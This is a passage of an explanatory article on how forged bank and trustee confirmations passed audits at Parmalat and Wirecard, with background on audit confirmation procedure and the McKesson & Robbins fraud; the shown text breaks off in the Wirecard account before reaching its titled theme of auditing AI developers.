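# Forged Bank Confirmations at Parmalat and Wirecard, and What They Teach About Auditing AI Developers

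## What is a bank confirmation, and why do auditors rely on it?

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003, a week after Bank of America denied issuing a document that showed Parmalat had €3.95 billion in a New York account. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020, after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. Auditors had approved both companies' earlier accounts after receiving what looked like outside proof that the money existed.

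Accountants call that kind of proof a confirmation, which is a reply to the auditor from an outside party (the confirming party) about a fact, such as a balance, that the auditee (the company under audit) has stated. A bank confirmation comes from the bank that holds the account. Parmalat's document appeared to be one, but it was forged and the account did not exist, according to *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, an announcement of a fraud complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reported at the time that the bank's denial came on 17 December 2003. Wirecard's case involved a trustee, someone who says they hold money at a bank for the auditee. A trustee confirmation is a letter from the trustee, and the bank has no part in it. In a statement quoted in FinTech Futures' *Wirecard shares plummet as it announces €1.9bn of missing cash*,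 Wirecard referred to "spurious balance confirmations" from a trustee, meant to deceive the auditor.

### What an audit promises

A company's management prepares its accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly "in all material respects", which roughly means free of any error or fraud big enough to matter to an investor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1000* (2024) requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute.

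Auditors offer high rather than absolute assurance mostly because of cost. The American Institute of Accountants, then the profession's national body, explained this in 1939, in the first of its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). An auditor would have to examine every transaction to rule out every fraud, and most businesses could not afford that. So auditors test samples, and the Institute insisted that the auditor is in no sense an "insurer or guarantor". It also let auditors rely on the integrity of the client's organisation until something aroused suspicion, whereas the PCAOB now tells them to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty.

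When a company lists cash in its accounts, it claims, among other things, that the money existed on the balance sheet date and that the company had a right to it. To test existence, an auditor starts from the entry in the books and looks for the asset itself. An auditor can easily inspect a lorry, but a bank deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer, so there is no object to inspect, and the record that counts is in the bank's ledger. The auditor can't normally read that ledger, so the auditor asks the bank.

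A bank's reply to a confirmation request can be forged. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work when something suggests a fake. A good enough forgery will look genuine, so most of the protection has to come from how the auditor obtains the reply.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a company's books show €200 million in an account at a foreign bank. The steps described here follow the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the current US standard on confirmations, but the basic procedure is much older.

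The auditor first chooses which balances to confirm, considering how the company manages its cash and whom it deals with. If the company made this choice itself, it would offer the real accounts and leave out the invented €200 million.

The confirming party has to know the fact, and the auditor has to consider anything that bears on that party's motives or its independence from the auditee. A dishonest auditee would nominate an accomplice, or somebody who depends on it too much to refuse. In the explanation of its rules published as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), the PCAOB warns that a firm's staff may give in to pressure to falsify a reply if the auditee is the firm's only customer or a major one. The auditee's managers can also steer the auditor away from an inconvenient party by saying that it is unlikely to answer.

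The auditor then needs the confirming party's address, which the auditee typically supplies. Some auditors compare it with the postal address or email domain on the confirming party's own website, and the PCAOB lets auditors choose how to check it. Without such a check, the auditee could supply the address of a mailbox it controls and answer the letter itself. Every later step would then proceed normally, even though the auditor was corresponding directly with the forger.

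The auditor sends the request directly to the bank, because company staff who handled it could destroy it or change the figure in it, and would also learn what a convincing reply had to look like. Some requests state the balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, while others leave the figure blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB considers the blank form potentially better evidence, because a clerk can agree to a printed number without looking anything up, but fewer recipients answer it. A request that asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees is the weakest kind, since silence may just mean that nobody opened the letter.

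Many banks now answer confirmation requests only through an electronic intermediary. The auditor must then find out whether the intermediary's safeguards against tampering work and whether the auditee can override them.

The bank must send its reply directly to the auditor. If the reply passed through the company being audited, the company could alter it, or forge one if no real reply existed. Signs of interference include a reply from a different address than the one on the request, a missing signature, and no trace of the auditor's original letter. If the bank mistakenly sends its reply to anyone else, the auditor must request it again, and an answer given only by telephone does not count as a response. PCAOB inspectors have nonetheless found audits in which company personnel helped to send or receive the confirmations.

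The auditor then compares the bank's reply with the company's books. If the bank reports €20 million and the books show €200 million, the difference is a "confirmation exception" under the standard. If the company made the comparison itself, it could falsely report a match and file the letter away.

The auditor has to follow up if the bank's reply differs from the company's records or if the bank doesn't reply. Some differences are innocent, such as a payment in transit on the last day of the year. The auditor has to work out whether a difference points to a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls or both, and this generally requires information from outside the company. If the bank doesn't reply, the auditor chases it and then tries another check, such as viewing the account directly on the bank's secure website. If the auditor leaves this last step to the company, the company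 supplies plausible explanations instead, each with a document attached.

### Source and route

All of these precautions address whether the source knows the fact and who controls the route its answer takes. These are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because a real bank letter that comes straight from the bank is reliable on both counts.

A landlord who wants to know what an applicant earns faces the same two questions. The applicant's employer certainly knows, but if the applicant emails over a payslip, he has both the opportunity and a reason to inflate the figure. The landlord could instead look up the employer's switchboard number and call the payroll office, which would get the information from the same source without letting the applicant control how it arrives.

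An evidence channel is the source of a piece of evidence together with the route by which it reaches the auditor. To control a channel is to be able to choose, alter, delay or withhold what passes through it. The applicant with the payslip can do all four, and could, for example, send last year's payslip if this year's is worse.

A source can know the truth and still lie about it, so the auditor has to consider its motives as well as its knowledge.

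The usual ranking of audit evidence follows from the same concern. The PCAOB generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. Each preference removes an opportunity for the company, whose claim is in doubt, to interfere. An independent bank has no stake in the company's share price. Fewer people handle a letter sent directly to the auditor, and an original is harder to doctor than a scan, whose reliability depends on whoever made and kept it.

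The preference for outside evidence concerns where a document comes from, while the other two concern how it reaches the auditor, so the same document can rank high on one and low on the others. This is commonly the case with a bank statement that the company downloads and forwards as a file. The bank is an excellent source, but the company controls the whole route to the auditor. The PCAOB accepts such files as evidence only if the auditor learns how the company received and handled them, and then tests either the files for changes or the company's controls over them. The PCAOB also holds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. That seems plainly right when one party controls the route, because someone who forged one month's statement could forge the other months' too.

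### McKesson & Robbins

American auditors learned much of this from a fraud exposed in December 1938 at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under assumed names. According to the SEC's findings of December 1940 (reprinted in SEC, 1968), the company reported more than $87 million in assets at the end of 1937. About $19 million of that was fictitious: $10 million in inventory, $9 million owed by customers, and $75,000 in the bank.

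McKesson's invented business was a foreign trade in crude drugs. On paper, the company bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which also stored them. A sales agency, W. W. Smith & Company, sold them abroad, and a Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, handled the payments. All seven firms were fictitious or fronts. One brother ran their offices and mailing addresses from outside McKesson. The scheme's paperwork consisted of printed letterheads, forged credit reports and monthly bank statements.

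The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., spent 21,000 chargeable hours on the 1937 audit of McKesson, including its branches, according to a confidential letter from the American Institute of Accountants (1939) to its members. They testified that letters from the five suppliers, stating how much McKesson stock each one held, came by mail directly to the auditors' own offices, as a careful auditor would want. The letters were still forged, because Musica had created the suppliers himself, and direct delivery doesn't protect against a fraudster who controls the source.

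The customers named in the books, by contrast, were real foreign firms, but they had not done the recorded business with McKesson, so letters to their true addresses would very probably have brought denials. The auditors never wrote to them, because the president had asked them not to and they thought it unnecessary. The books showed large collections after the year's end, and W. W. Smith had guaranteed the customers' accounts against losses of up to $900,000. Both the collections and the guarantee came from Musica's fronts.

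Price, Waterhouse argued that no audit at a sensible price can catch a conspiracy led by a company's own president. The supplier letters give this some support, since collusion defeated a direct confirmation there. But the customers were not part of the conspiracy, and until the middle of 1935 the imaginary goods were supposedly in McKesson's own plant at Bridgeport, Connecticut, where an auditor could have asked to see them. The SEC concluded that inspecting the stock and confirming the customers' debts should have exposed the overstatement. It thought that checking every transaction would only have covered more of the same fictitious documents. It also rejected many auditors' view that a verified bank balance proved the business behind it was genuine, because confirming the balance had not proved that in this case. Where a company trades through agents whom the auditor knows only from that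 engagement, the SEC wanted the agents' reliability established by "completely independent methods".

The profession had already changed its own procedures by then. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made two optional steps generally accepted procedure wherever they were "practicable and reasonable" and the sums were significant. Auditors would write directly to customers to confirm what they owed, and would attend the counting of stock. For goods held by outside custodians, the Institute accepted a direct written confirmation but required further inquiries where the amount was a significant part of the company's assets, the situation the five Canadian suppliers had exploited. It added no rule for bank deposits, although Robert Montgomery's auditing textbook had stressed the importance of confirming them as early as 1912, according to the SEC notice. From March 1941, under an amendment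 in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), an auditor who skipped a normal procedure, such as writing to customers, on a significant item had to name the omission in the published certificate and give the reason.

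## How did a forged Bank of America letter pass Parmalat's audit?

The account in the forged letter supposedly belonged to Bonlat Financing Corporation, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat had no real business. Parmalat used it to hide losses, and the invented bank balance helped disguise those losses as assets in the group's accounts.

### What Bonlat was for

Parmalat had borrowed heavily to expand abroad, and by the mid-1990s its South American operations were losing money. Its founder and chairman, Calisto Tanzi, was also diverting company funds to his family's other businesses, including the travel group Parmatour. Parmalat needed new loans to cover all this, and lenders would keep lending only if it looked healthy. So from about 1995, according to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* of July 2004, Parmalat moved its losses into subsidiaries that existed only on paper.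 Fausto Tonna, the chief financial officer until March 2003, admitted that the purpose was "to unload" the losses.

Suppose customers owe a Parmalat subsidiary €100 million and will never pay. Accurate accounts would show a €100 million loss. Instead, the subsidiary sells the debt to Bonlat at full price, on credit, and reports no loss. Bonlat records the worthless customer debt as a €100 million asset. When accountants combine the subsidiaries into one set of group accounts, they cancel out what group members owe each other, but Bonlat's asset remains. The group therefore looks €100 million richer than it is until someone checks whether the customers can pay.

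An unpaid debt that gets older every year invites questions, so Parmalat's accountants also gave Bonlat a trade that seemed to bring in money. *Corporate Governance Failures* (2005), a law review note by Claudio Storelli that draws on the managers' testimony, describes a fictitious sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. Tonna remarked that this came to 60 gallons of milk for every Cuban. The fictitious sale was based on a real but far smaller contract. *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (2005), Judge Lewis Kaplan's ruling in a New York suit by buyers of Parmalat's shares and bonds, records their claim that a Chilean subsidiary sold the same importer 7,000 to 8,000 tons a year.

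If Bonlat had really made such sales, it would have had to keep the proceeds somewhere, so it needed a bank account. Cash also had an advantage over customer debts, because an auditor has to judge whether debts can be collected but only has to establish that a deposit at a large American bank exists.

Bonlat reportedly had to satisfy its auditor four times a year. According to testimony that Storelli cites, Tonna and an internal accountant called Gianfranco Bocchi estimated each quarter how much debt Bonlat had built up. Tonna's deputy, Luciano Del Soldato, worked out what results the group needed to show. The accounting staff then made documents to fit the numbers.

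Bonlat began in 1998 with about €1.5 billion of non-existent assets, which Parmalat moved over from two older shell companies. The SEC put Bonlat's non-existent assets at about $2 billion by the end of 2001, $7 billion a year later and €8.6 billion by September 2003. The Bank of America account was the part that Parmalat presented as cash and securities. The SEC's *Complaint* of 29 December 2003 describes how Grant Thornton's Italian firm relied on the forged letter to certify Bonlat's 2002 accounts, and how the €3.95 billion passed from Bonlat's books into the group's accounts for 2002 and then into those for June 2003. By autumn 2003 the group was reporting €4.2 billion of cash and equivalents, and on Storelli's figures all but about €300 million of it was the Bonlat account.

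### Why Bonlat had a different auditor from the group

Italian law required Parmalat to change its main auditor in 1999. Such a rule should bring in people with no stake in the previous auditor's opinions. Deloitte & Touche's Italian firm took over the group audit, but the outgoing auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian firm, was allowed to stay on at subsidiaries, and Bonlat was one of those it kept. *CFO* magazine's account of the collapse, *Parmalat*, put Grant Thornton's remaining share at up to 49% of Parmalat's assets.

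Several of the people involved told prosecutors that this was deliberate. According to the investors' complaint, which relied on statements by Tonna and Bocchi, Parmalat and Grant Thornton's Italian firm feared that a new auditor would find the false transactions, so they moved them to a new company that Grant Thornton would go on auditing. Judge Kaplan's opinion repeats this account but doesn't find that it happened, because a court has to assume a complaint's facts are true when it decides whether to dismiss the case. Del Soldato likewise said that Parmalat set up Bonlat on the advice of two Grant Thornton partners. In December, l'Unità (2003) quoted the prosecutors' request for custody, according to which Grant Thornton offered to set up the Cayman company itself. Tonna, Bocchi and Del Soldato were all facing charges when they talked and had an obvious reason to share the blame, but the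 dates fit their story, since Parmalat created Bonlat just before the rule took effect.

The law had brought in Deloitte to look at Parmalat's accounts afresh. *Il caso Parmalat* (MariaKatia Di Staso, 2004) describes Deloitte as the principal auditor and Grant Thornton as the secondary one. Unnamed auditors told The CFO that Deloitte did no checks of its own on Bonlat's accounts at Bank of America; Deloitte declined to comment but denied negligence. If the unnamed auditors were right, Deloitte's opinion on most of the group's cash depended on Grant Thornton's opinion of Bonlat, which depended on a single letter.

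### The letter of 6 March 2003

American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* (January 2004) gives the fullest description of the letter. The letter was on Bank of America stationery and listed three accounts: a demand deposit of $336 million and securities deposits of $849 million and $3.54 billion. It carried the signature of a real employee at the bank's New York office, where Grant Thornton's request had supposedly gone, but she said she had never signed it. The bank said that it had never received the request and that the accounts had never existed.

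According to the SEC, Parmalat forged the letter and a set of statements for the account. Tonna said they had picked Bank of America at random and produced the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer. Italian prosecutors confirmed to the press that a scanner was used, and Just Food's *Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy*, citing the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, reported that the forgers had used it to copy the bank's logo.

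It is harder to say who made the 6 March letter. Prosecutors accused Bocchi of faking bank account details, according to a news report from the time, *Parmalat auditor grilled on fate of lost billions*. (The "auditor" in the headline is Bocchi, who worked for Parmalat.) He and a colleague, Claudio Pessina, who kept the books of the foreign companies, both confessed to a part in the fraud and took plea bargains in 2005. The judgment on Tanzi's final appeal, the Corte di Cassazione's *Cassazione Penale, sez. V, 20 luglio 2011, n. 28932* (2011), records that their confessions also served as evidence against him. This evidence points to Parmalat's own accounts department but doesn't identify who made the letter. The computer used to make it may have been destroyed. Del Soldato reportedly told a subordinate to destroy a laptop "with a hammer", and one Parmalat executive described such an order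 for a computer that held a false Bank of America logo.

It is unclear whether Grant Thornton sent its confirmation request itself or gave it to Parmalat to post. People often say that Parmalat was given the request, kept it and wrote the answer, which would be a textbook case of a company controlling the evidence its auditor receives. The evidence for this account is thin. It comes from press reports, and at least one of them treated the question as open. American Banker reported that Bonlat told Grant Thornton about the three accounts and authorised it to verify them, and that Grant Thornton then prepared a request, but the magazine called it unclear whether the auditor sent the request or let the Parmalat company mail it. Neither of the SEC's complaints discusses the point. The Corte di Cassazione's narrative calls the letter false and says that Bonlat's certification rested on it, but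 does not mention a request.

The bank said it never received the request, which narrows the possibilities. If the request had reached the New York office, the bank would presumably have replied in March, as it did in December, that Bonlat had no account. Parmalat may have taken the envelope and never posted it. Grant Thornton may have posted it to an address supplied by Parmalat, where an accomplice could collect it. Or perhaps nobody sent a request, and the forged letter arrived anyway. Auditors can prevent the first by posting the request themselves, but preventing the second requires an independent check of the address.

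How the reply reached Grant Thornton is no better documented. American Banker wrote only that it "surfaced" three months after the request, and Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* says only that Grant Thornton "obtained" the document during its audit of Bonlat. Neither says whether it came by post, by fax or from somebody at Parmalat. The route matters because a letter that reached the auditor through Parmalat should have counted for little as evidence, however convincing its logo.

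The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm* reported a broader allegation by investors, who claimed that "on at least eight occasions" Grant Thornton failed to send confirmation requests to third parties in its audits of Parmalat's subsidiaries. This claim was made in a lawsuit and does not settle what happened to the Bonlat request. If it is true, the missing request was part of a habit, and Parmalat's staff could have known that a real reply was unlikely to arrive and contradict a forged one.

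### Epicurum and the doubts of 2003

The forged letter went undetected for nine months. A different invented asset led to its exposure, along with investors who had been asking for some time why a company with so much cash kept borrowing. Philip Middleton of the accounting firm Ernst & Young told The CFO that Parmalat was earning about €75 million a year on €3.9 billion of deposits while paying €400 million in interest on its debt. It could have saved most of that interest by using the deposits to pay off debt.

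Parmalat answered questions about its cash by telling investors in 2001 that most of it was in high-quality investments in "solid European jurisdictions", and telling Consob, Italy's stock-market regulator, in 2003 that it was there to support expansion. Consob began watching the company closely after February 2003, when Parmalat announced a new bond and withdrew it a day later because the market reacted so badly. On 22 September, according to the Corte di Cassazione, Consob asked Parmalat for details and documents about the money at Bank of America. This was the right question, almost three months before the fraud came out, but Consob put it to the company being audited, which replied with reassurances on 10 November.

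Consob had also asked about Epicurum, an investment fund in the Cayman Islands with nominal capital of $50,000. Tonna testified that by 2002 Bonlat's invented assets had grown too large to manage, and Time's *How It All Went So Sour* explains that Parmalat created Epicurum to take over some of them. Parmalat acquired its stake by "selling" the fund about €500 million of debt that Parmatour, the Tanzi family's travel business, owed to Bonlat. The fund received no cash, so it had none to return to Parmalat.

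The stake in Epicurum was much easier to question than a bank balance. An auditor may accept a letter from a famous bank without inquiring further, but a stake in an unknown fund raises the question of what the fund owns. A different auditor, Deloitte, also reviewed the stake. It declined to accept Epicurum's value, on 31 October according to Storelli; the SEC dates the refusal to sign the half-year accounts to 11 November. Di Staso writes that once Epicurum became known, attention turned to the company that held the stake. That company, Bonlat, also held the Bank of America account.

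Parmalat promised to liquidate its investment in Epicurum and use the money to repay bonds. On 8 December it admitted that it could not get the money out, and it missed a €150 million bond repayment due that day. Tanzi privately told Luciano Silingardi, a trusted friend and fellow director, that Epicurum was empty and that there was no other cash. Silingardi resigned the next day.

### The meeting of 9 December

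On 9 December Tanzi and his son Stefano, also a senior executive, met a New York private equity firm to discuss a possible buyout. One of the Tanzis mentioned that Parmalat was short of cash. A representative of the firm pointed out that the company's accounts showed plenty. According to the SEC, Stefano Tanzi answered that the cash was not there and that Parmalat had only €500 million. Del Soldato, by then chief financial officer, joined the meeting and added that the debt was actually €10 billion, because Parmalat had never bought back the €2.9 billion of its own bonds listed as repurchased on its balance sheet.

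The firm sent its restructuring specialists the next day. They told the Tanzis that the firm would stay involved only if Parmalat made all this public. The Tanzis refused, and the talks ended. That same day, 10 December, Calisto Tanzi met the chairman of Consob and reassured him again.

So the founder's family had told outsiders the truth about the cash before the public heard anything. The buyout firm found out that the cash was missing without forensic work, by reading the published accounts and asking the owners about an obvious contradiction. The owners by then wanted a rescue and had little left to gain by lying to the rescuer. They repeated the lie to Consob's chairman, who could still stop them from using it.

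### The second inquiry

Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton wrote to Bank of America again. This time the bank answered, in what Storelli describes as a three-line fax, that Bonlat had no account with it and that the document of 6 March was false. According to Accountancy Age, Grant Thornton said it immediately informed Consob and the prosecutors.

Sources disagree on when the bank answered. The CFO puts it as early as November. Storelli says 9 December in one place but elsewhere dates the inquiry to 19 December. The Corte di Cassazione gives both 17 and 19 December. When Parmalat disclosed the forgery on Friday 19 December, it said the bank had told Grant Thornton on Wednesday, 17 December, the Taipei Times reported that week.

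The 17th is by far the most likely date. It comes from the company's own disclosure two days later, and it fits Grant Thornton's claim that it raised the alarm at once. The SEC also places the bank's denial some days after the 9 December meeting. The CFO gives no source for its November date, and its own list of key dates puts the bank's statement on 19 December.

The Corte di Cassazione seems to have confused two separate episodes. It says the bank's letter caused Consob to summon Tanzi, and it dates their conversation to 10 December, which is the only real argument for dating the letter to the 9th. But that meeting was about the €500 million Parmalat had failed to recover from Epicurum, and a *Financial Times* headline of 9 December, which Di Staso cites, already reported Parmalat meeting the regulator over it. 19 December is when the public learned of the bank's answer.

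Parmalat's shares fell 66% that Friday. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 24 December, and the SEC sued it five days later for selling securities in the United States on the basis of false accounts. That case ended in July 2004, when Parmalat accepted a permanent injunction without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC. A Milan court sentenced Tanzi to ten years in prison in 2008 for market manipulation, obstructing Consob and his part in the false audit certificates, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2010.

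### What was different the second time

Grant Thornton tried twice to ask Bank of America much the same question. The first request never reached the bank, and the auditor received a forged letter confirming three accounts. The second request did reach the bank, which denied that any of the accounts existed.

The other differences are smaller. The first inquiry was routine, and Grant Thornton had no evident reason to expect trouble. The second followed a regulator's demand, just after Parmalat had failed to pay a bond. Grant Thornton also appears to have been checking the earlier reply this time as well as the balance, since the bank could hardly have called the 6 March document false unless the auditor had shown or described it to the bank. Grant Thornton could have checked the letter in March by calling the employee whose signature was on it, using a number from the bank's own switchboard.

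Consob had pressed Parmalat about the Bank of America money since September but learned nothing, because the answers came from Parmalat itself. The forgery was exposed only after somebody was suspicious enough to write to the bank.

Grant Thornton's Italian firm maintained that the forgery had deceived it too. "If anything, it was we who were victims of grave fraud," its head, Lorenzo Penca, said in a statement carried by the Taipei Times in late December 2003. The firm added that it had never devised or helped to produce any scheme to hide Parmalat's true position, and that it had only ever audited the company. Prosecutors and investors disputed this. The forged letter fits both accounts, because it could have been made either to deceive honest auditors or to give complicit ones something to put in the file. Evidence of who posted the first request, and to what address, would help to decide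 between them.

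## How did escrow balances that did not exist pass Wirecard's audits?

Wirecard's auditor, the German firm of Ernst & Young (EY), accepted letters from a trustee as evidence that the money existed. This made the managers' task easier than that of Parmalat's forgers, who had to imitate a bank. The trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services, was a small Singapore company whose director was willing to write that he held Wirecard's money. The money was supposedly in escrow accounts, in which a third party holds money as security until agreed conditions are met. The Irish Times, carrying a Financial Times report, put the supposed total at about €150 million at the end of 2015 and €1.9 billion by June 2020. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for every year from 2015 to 2018.

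### What third-party acquiring was

When a shopper pays by card, a firm called an acquirer collects the money through the card network and passes it to the merchant, minus a fee. Wirecard was an acquirer. It reported that, where it lacked licences, it sent merchants to partner firms, which processed the payments and shared the fees with it. Wirecard called this business third-party acquiring, or TPA.

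KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board ordered after critical press reports, describes how the contracts worked. Three Wirecard subsidiaries, in Dubai, Dublin and the Munich suburb of Aschheim, dealt with three partners. If merchants paid €10 million in fees in one quarter and the partner's commission was €5 million, the Wirecard subsidiary would report all €10 million as revenue, the commission as a cost, and the remaining €5 million as a debt the partner owed it.

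Wirecard had no contract with these merchants. To find out what they had earned, its subsidiaries relied on a statement that each partner e-mailed every quarter. Wirecard told KPMG that staff compared the totals with data from the partner's own payment system and accepted differences of up to 5%.

On paper the business was very profitable. According to Financial Times articles quoted by KPMG, an internal Wirecard spreadsheet showed that the three partners brought in €541 million of revenue in 2016, just over half the group's total, and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. One partner handled €4.2 billion of the €62 billion in payments Wirecard processed that year, and Wirecard supposedly made more profit on those payments than on all the rest.

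Wirecard's insolvency administrator later found that the TPA business probably did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. Munich prosecutors allege that the results for 2015 to 2018 included fictitious TPA revenue, as DW's *Wirecard fraud trial begins in Germany* reported. They charged the former chief executive, Markus Braun, along with Oliver Bellenhaus, who had run the Dubai subsidiary, and Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting. Braun denies wrongdoing and says others ran a shadow operation without his knowledge.

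### Why the partners' payments went into escrow

If the TPA profits were fictitious, Wirecard had the same problem as Parmalat did with Bonlat's invented sales, because its books had to show the customers paying. It needed a way to show this without money arriving in an account whose statements an auditor could read.

If a shopper disputes a card payment, the acquirer may have to refund it, and if the merchant has gone bankrupt by then, the acquirer bears the loss. Wirecard's subsidiaries had promised in their contracts to cover their partners against such losses and against fines from the card networks. They backed the promise with cash that a trustee was supposed to hold in escrow. According to Wirecard's books, the partners therefore paid most of what they owed straight to the trustee. Wirecard would replace a partner's €5 million debt in its books with €5 million in escrow, though no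 money had passed through a Wirecard account.

Acquirers commonly want security against refunds, so the arrangement would not have looked absurd to an auditor, but some of its features were odd. KPMG noted that the escrow balances grew roughly in step with the revenue from the partners. Until 2018, one of the three partners used no escrow and instead held back money it owed Wirecard. This protected the partner just as well, but Wirecard's books showed the withheld money as a receivable, whereas an escrow balance could be recorded as cash.

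KPMG questioned whether the escrow money, even if it existed, should have counted as cash. In 2016 Wirecard would have needed the partner's consent to withdraw it. If a balance fell below an agreed minimum, Wirecard would have had to put up other collateral, and KPMG saw signs that Wirecard didn't have enough. Wirecard had told the Financial Times that it could access the money "at any time", but the money was meant to protect the partner, and it would give little protection if Wirecard could remove it at will. Wirecard submitted a draft expert opinion defending its decision to count the money as cash, and KPMG accepted that the accounting rules left room for discretion.

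### €1 billion without bank statements

Wirecard's ledgers for 2016 to 2018 showed the partners paying around €1 billion into escrow and another €85 million into ordinary accounts at Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary. KPMG could trace the €85 million through the bank's statements, but it received no bank statements for the €1 billion, only the trustee's letters. About 92% of the money the partners had supposedly paid was therefore confirmed only by the trustee.

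Even the €85 million is limited evidence of a real business, because a bank statement proves that money arrived but not that the payer earned it by processing cards. In 2018, Wirecard also gave the two partners that made these payments unsecured credit lines of €150 million and €100 million. Anyone treating the €85 million as proof of a real business would have had to rule out that the partners were sending Wirecard's own money back to it. KPMG did not find that they had done so, and some of the payments may well have come before the loans.

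Alexander Geschonneck, the KPMG partner who led the inquiry, later told the German parliament that there were no bank documents for the escrow accounts. "For 2016 to 2018, there was just nothing," he said, according to the NZ Herald.

### The trustee

Citadelle provided accounting and company-secretarial services. Its director, R. Shanmugaratnam, was its sole shareholder and a signatory on its accounts at the Singapore bank OCBC, according to NewsDrum's *Indian-origin Singaporean, Briton deny charges of fraud*. He therefore knew what was in those accounts, which is the first requirement for a good confirming party.

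Shanmugaratnam was much less suitable in other respects. *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2026) describes how he got the role, based on the Singapore prosecutors' court documents. James Henry O'Sullivan, a British businessman, had hired Citadelle to set up companies in Singapore, and it became secretary to 30 of them. O'Sullivan was a long-time friend and business partner of Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, and introduced him to Shanmugaratnam before July 2015. Shanmugaratnam said that Marsalek then asked him to act as escrow agent between Wirecard companies and O'Sullivan's.

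The escrow holder was supposed to be neutral, but he owed much of his business to a friend of the Wirecard executive who had recruited him. The PCAOB warns about much the same risk with confirming parties that depend on a major customer.

KPMG asked for evidence that Wirecard had checked the reliability, finances or conflicts of interest of its trustee, Citadelle, before handing over such sums, and received none. Wirecard did not even have the trustee's annual accounts. After the collapse, Singapore's police and financial regulator investigated Citadelle on suspicion of falsifying accounts and running a trust business without a licence, The Edge Singapore reported. Even without access to any bank, EY could have asked who Citadelle was, who its clients were and whether it had a licence to hold other people's money.

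### The truthful reply of March 2016

EY nearly discovered in its first audit of the escrow balances that they did not exist. On 23 February 2016 Shanmugaratnam received EY's request to confirm every balance that Citadelle held for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015. EY wrote again in March and asked him to split the total between the companies.

In late March the trustee truthfully answered in writing that Citadelle had held "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" on that date, although Wirecard's accounts listed about €150 million held by Citadelle. The Financial Times report in The Irish Times attributed the slip to poor co-ordination between the people involved in Singapore, Dubai and Munich. Presumably nobody had yet told the trustee what to write.

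On 29 March EY e-mailed Wirecard and asked it to "clarify the matter". Von Erffa replied that the trustee had been referring only to "direct cash" and not to "trustee cash", and that EY would "surely" receive a second confirmation. He explained the contradiction by saying, "They always work on this in two departments."

The second confirmation came the same day. According to the prosecutors' account in Alkhatib's report, Marsalek had sent Shanmugaratnam draft wording for confirmation letters in March. Shanmugaratnam copied it into three letters on Citadelle's letterhead and e-mailed them to EY on 29 March, and EY in Germany acknowledged them that day. Each letter confirmed an escrow account, with balances from €30 million to more than €66 million.

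The Financial Times differs from the prosecutors on who received Citadelle's confirmation. It reports in one place that Citadelle's second e-mail went to Wirecard, and in another that the trustee confirmed the cash to EY. The prosecutors' account is more specific and includes EY's acknowledgement, so EY very probably received the letters directly from Citadelle, though Shanmugaratnam may have written to both Wirecard and EY.

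Up to this point the confirmation procedure had worked. EY had written directly to the trustee that supposedly held the money, and the trustee's reply differed from Wirecard's books by the entire balance. EY then raised the discrepancy with Wirecard, alerting its managers to the problem and giving them a chance to obtain a reply that matched the books.

It was natural for EY to ask its client about the discrepancy first, and the correction did come from the trustee himself. Von Erffa's explanation was also somewhat plausible, since a firm that looks after other people's money might distinguish its own deposits from what it holds in trust. But EY had asked about all balances, and the first reply had covered all of Citadelle's accounts. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they didn't know what "direct cash" meant. Von Erffa had also told EY what the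 trustee's next letter would say before it arrived, which should have made EY ask how much influence Wirecard had over the trustee.

EY now had two letters from the same man that, in their ordinary meaning, contradicted each other. A statement from OCBC would have helped where a third letter from him would not, but EY never obtained one. It later cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws as its reason for relying on the trustee.

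The evidence for this episode is good. Prosecutors produced EY's e-mail at the Munich trial, and the Financial Times saw von Erffa's reply. Bellenhaus, a defendant who had become the chief witness, told the judges that the first letter "caused a lot of action" inside the company. He had reasons to shift blame onto his co-defendants, but the documents show what happened even without his testimony. Von Erffa's lawyer declined to comment to the newspaper.

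### Who wrote the letters and who sent them

The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, claiming that Citadelle held a total of more than €1.1 billion of Wirecard's money. The total probably counts some of the supposed money more than once, because the letters covered balances in three different financial years. The amounts in each letter ranged from €20 million to €328 million. The Edge Singapore, citing the first charge sheets, reported that letters about late 2016 accounted for €475.5 million.

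Marsalek supplied the wording for the three letters of March 2016, which Citadelle sent to EY. In May 2016 Bellenhaus e-mailed Shanmugaratnam the text for a letter to Wirecard's Irish subsidiary and asked him to confirm an additional €41.5 million as of 31 March. Shanmugaratnam prepared letters for this sum and for €30.3 million in another account. He e-mailed them to Bellenhaus, so Wirecard handled these letters, unlike the March ones.

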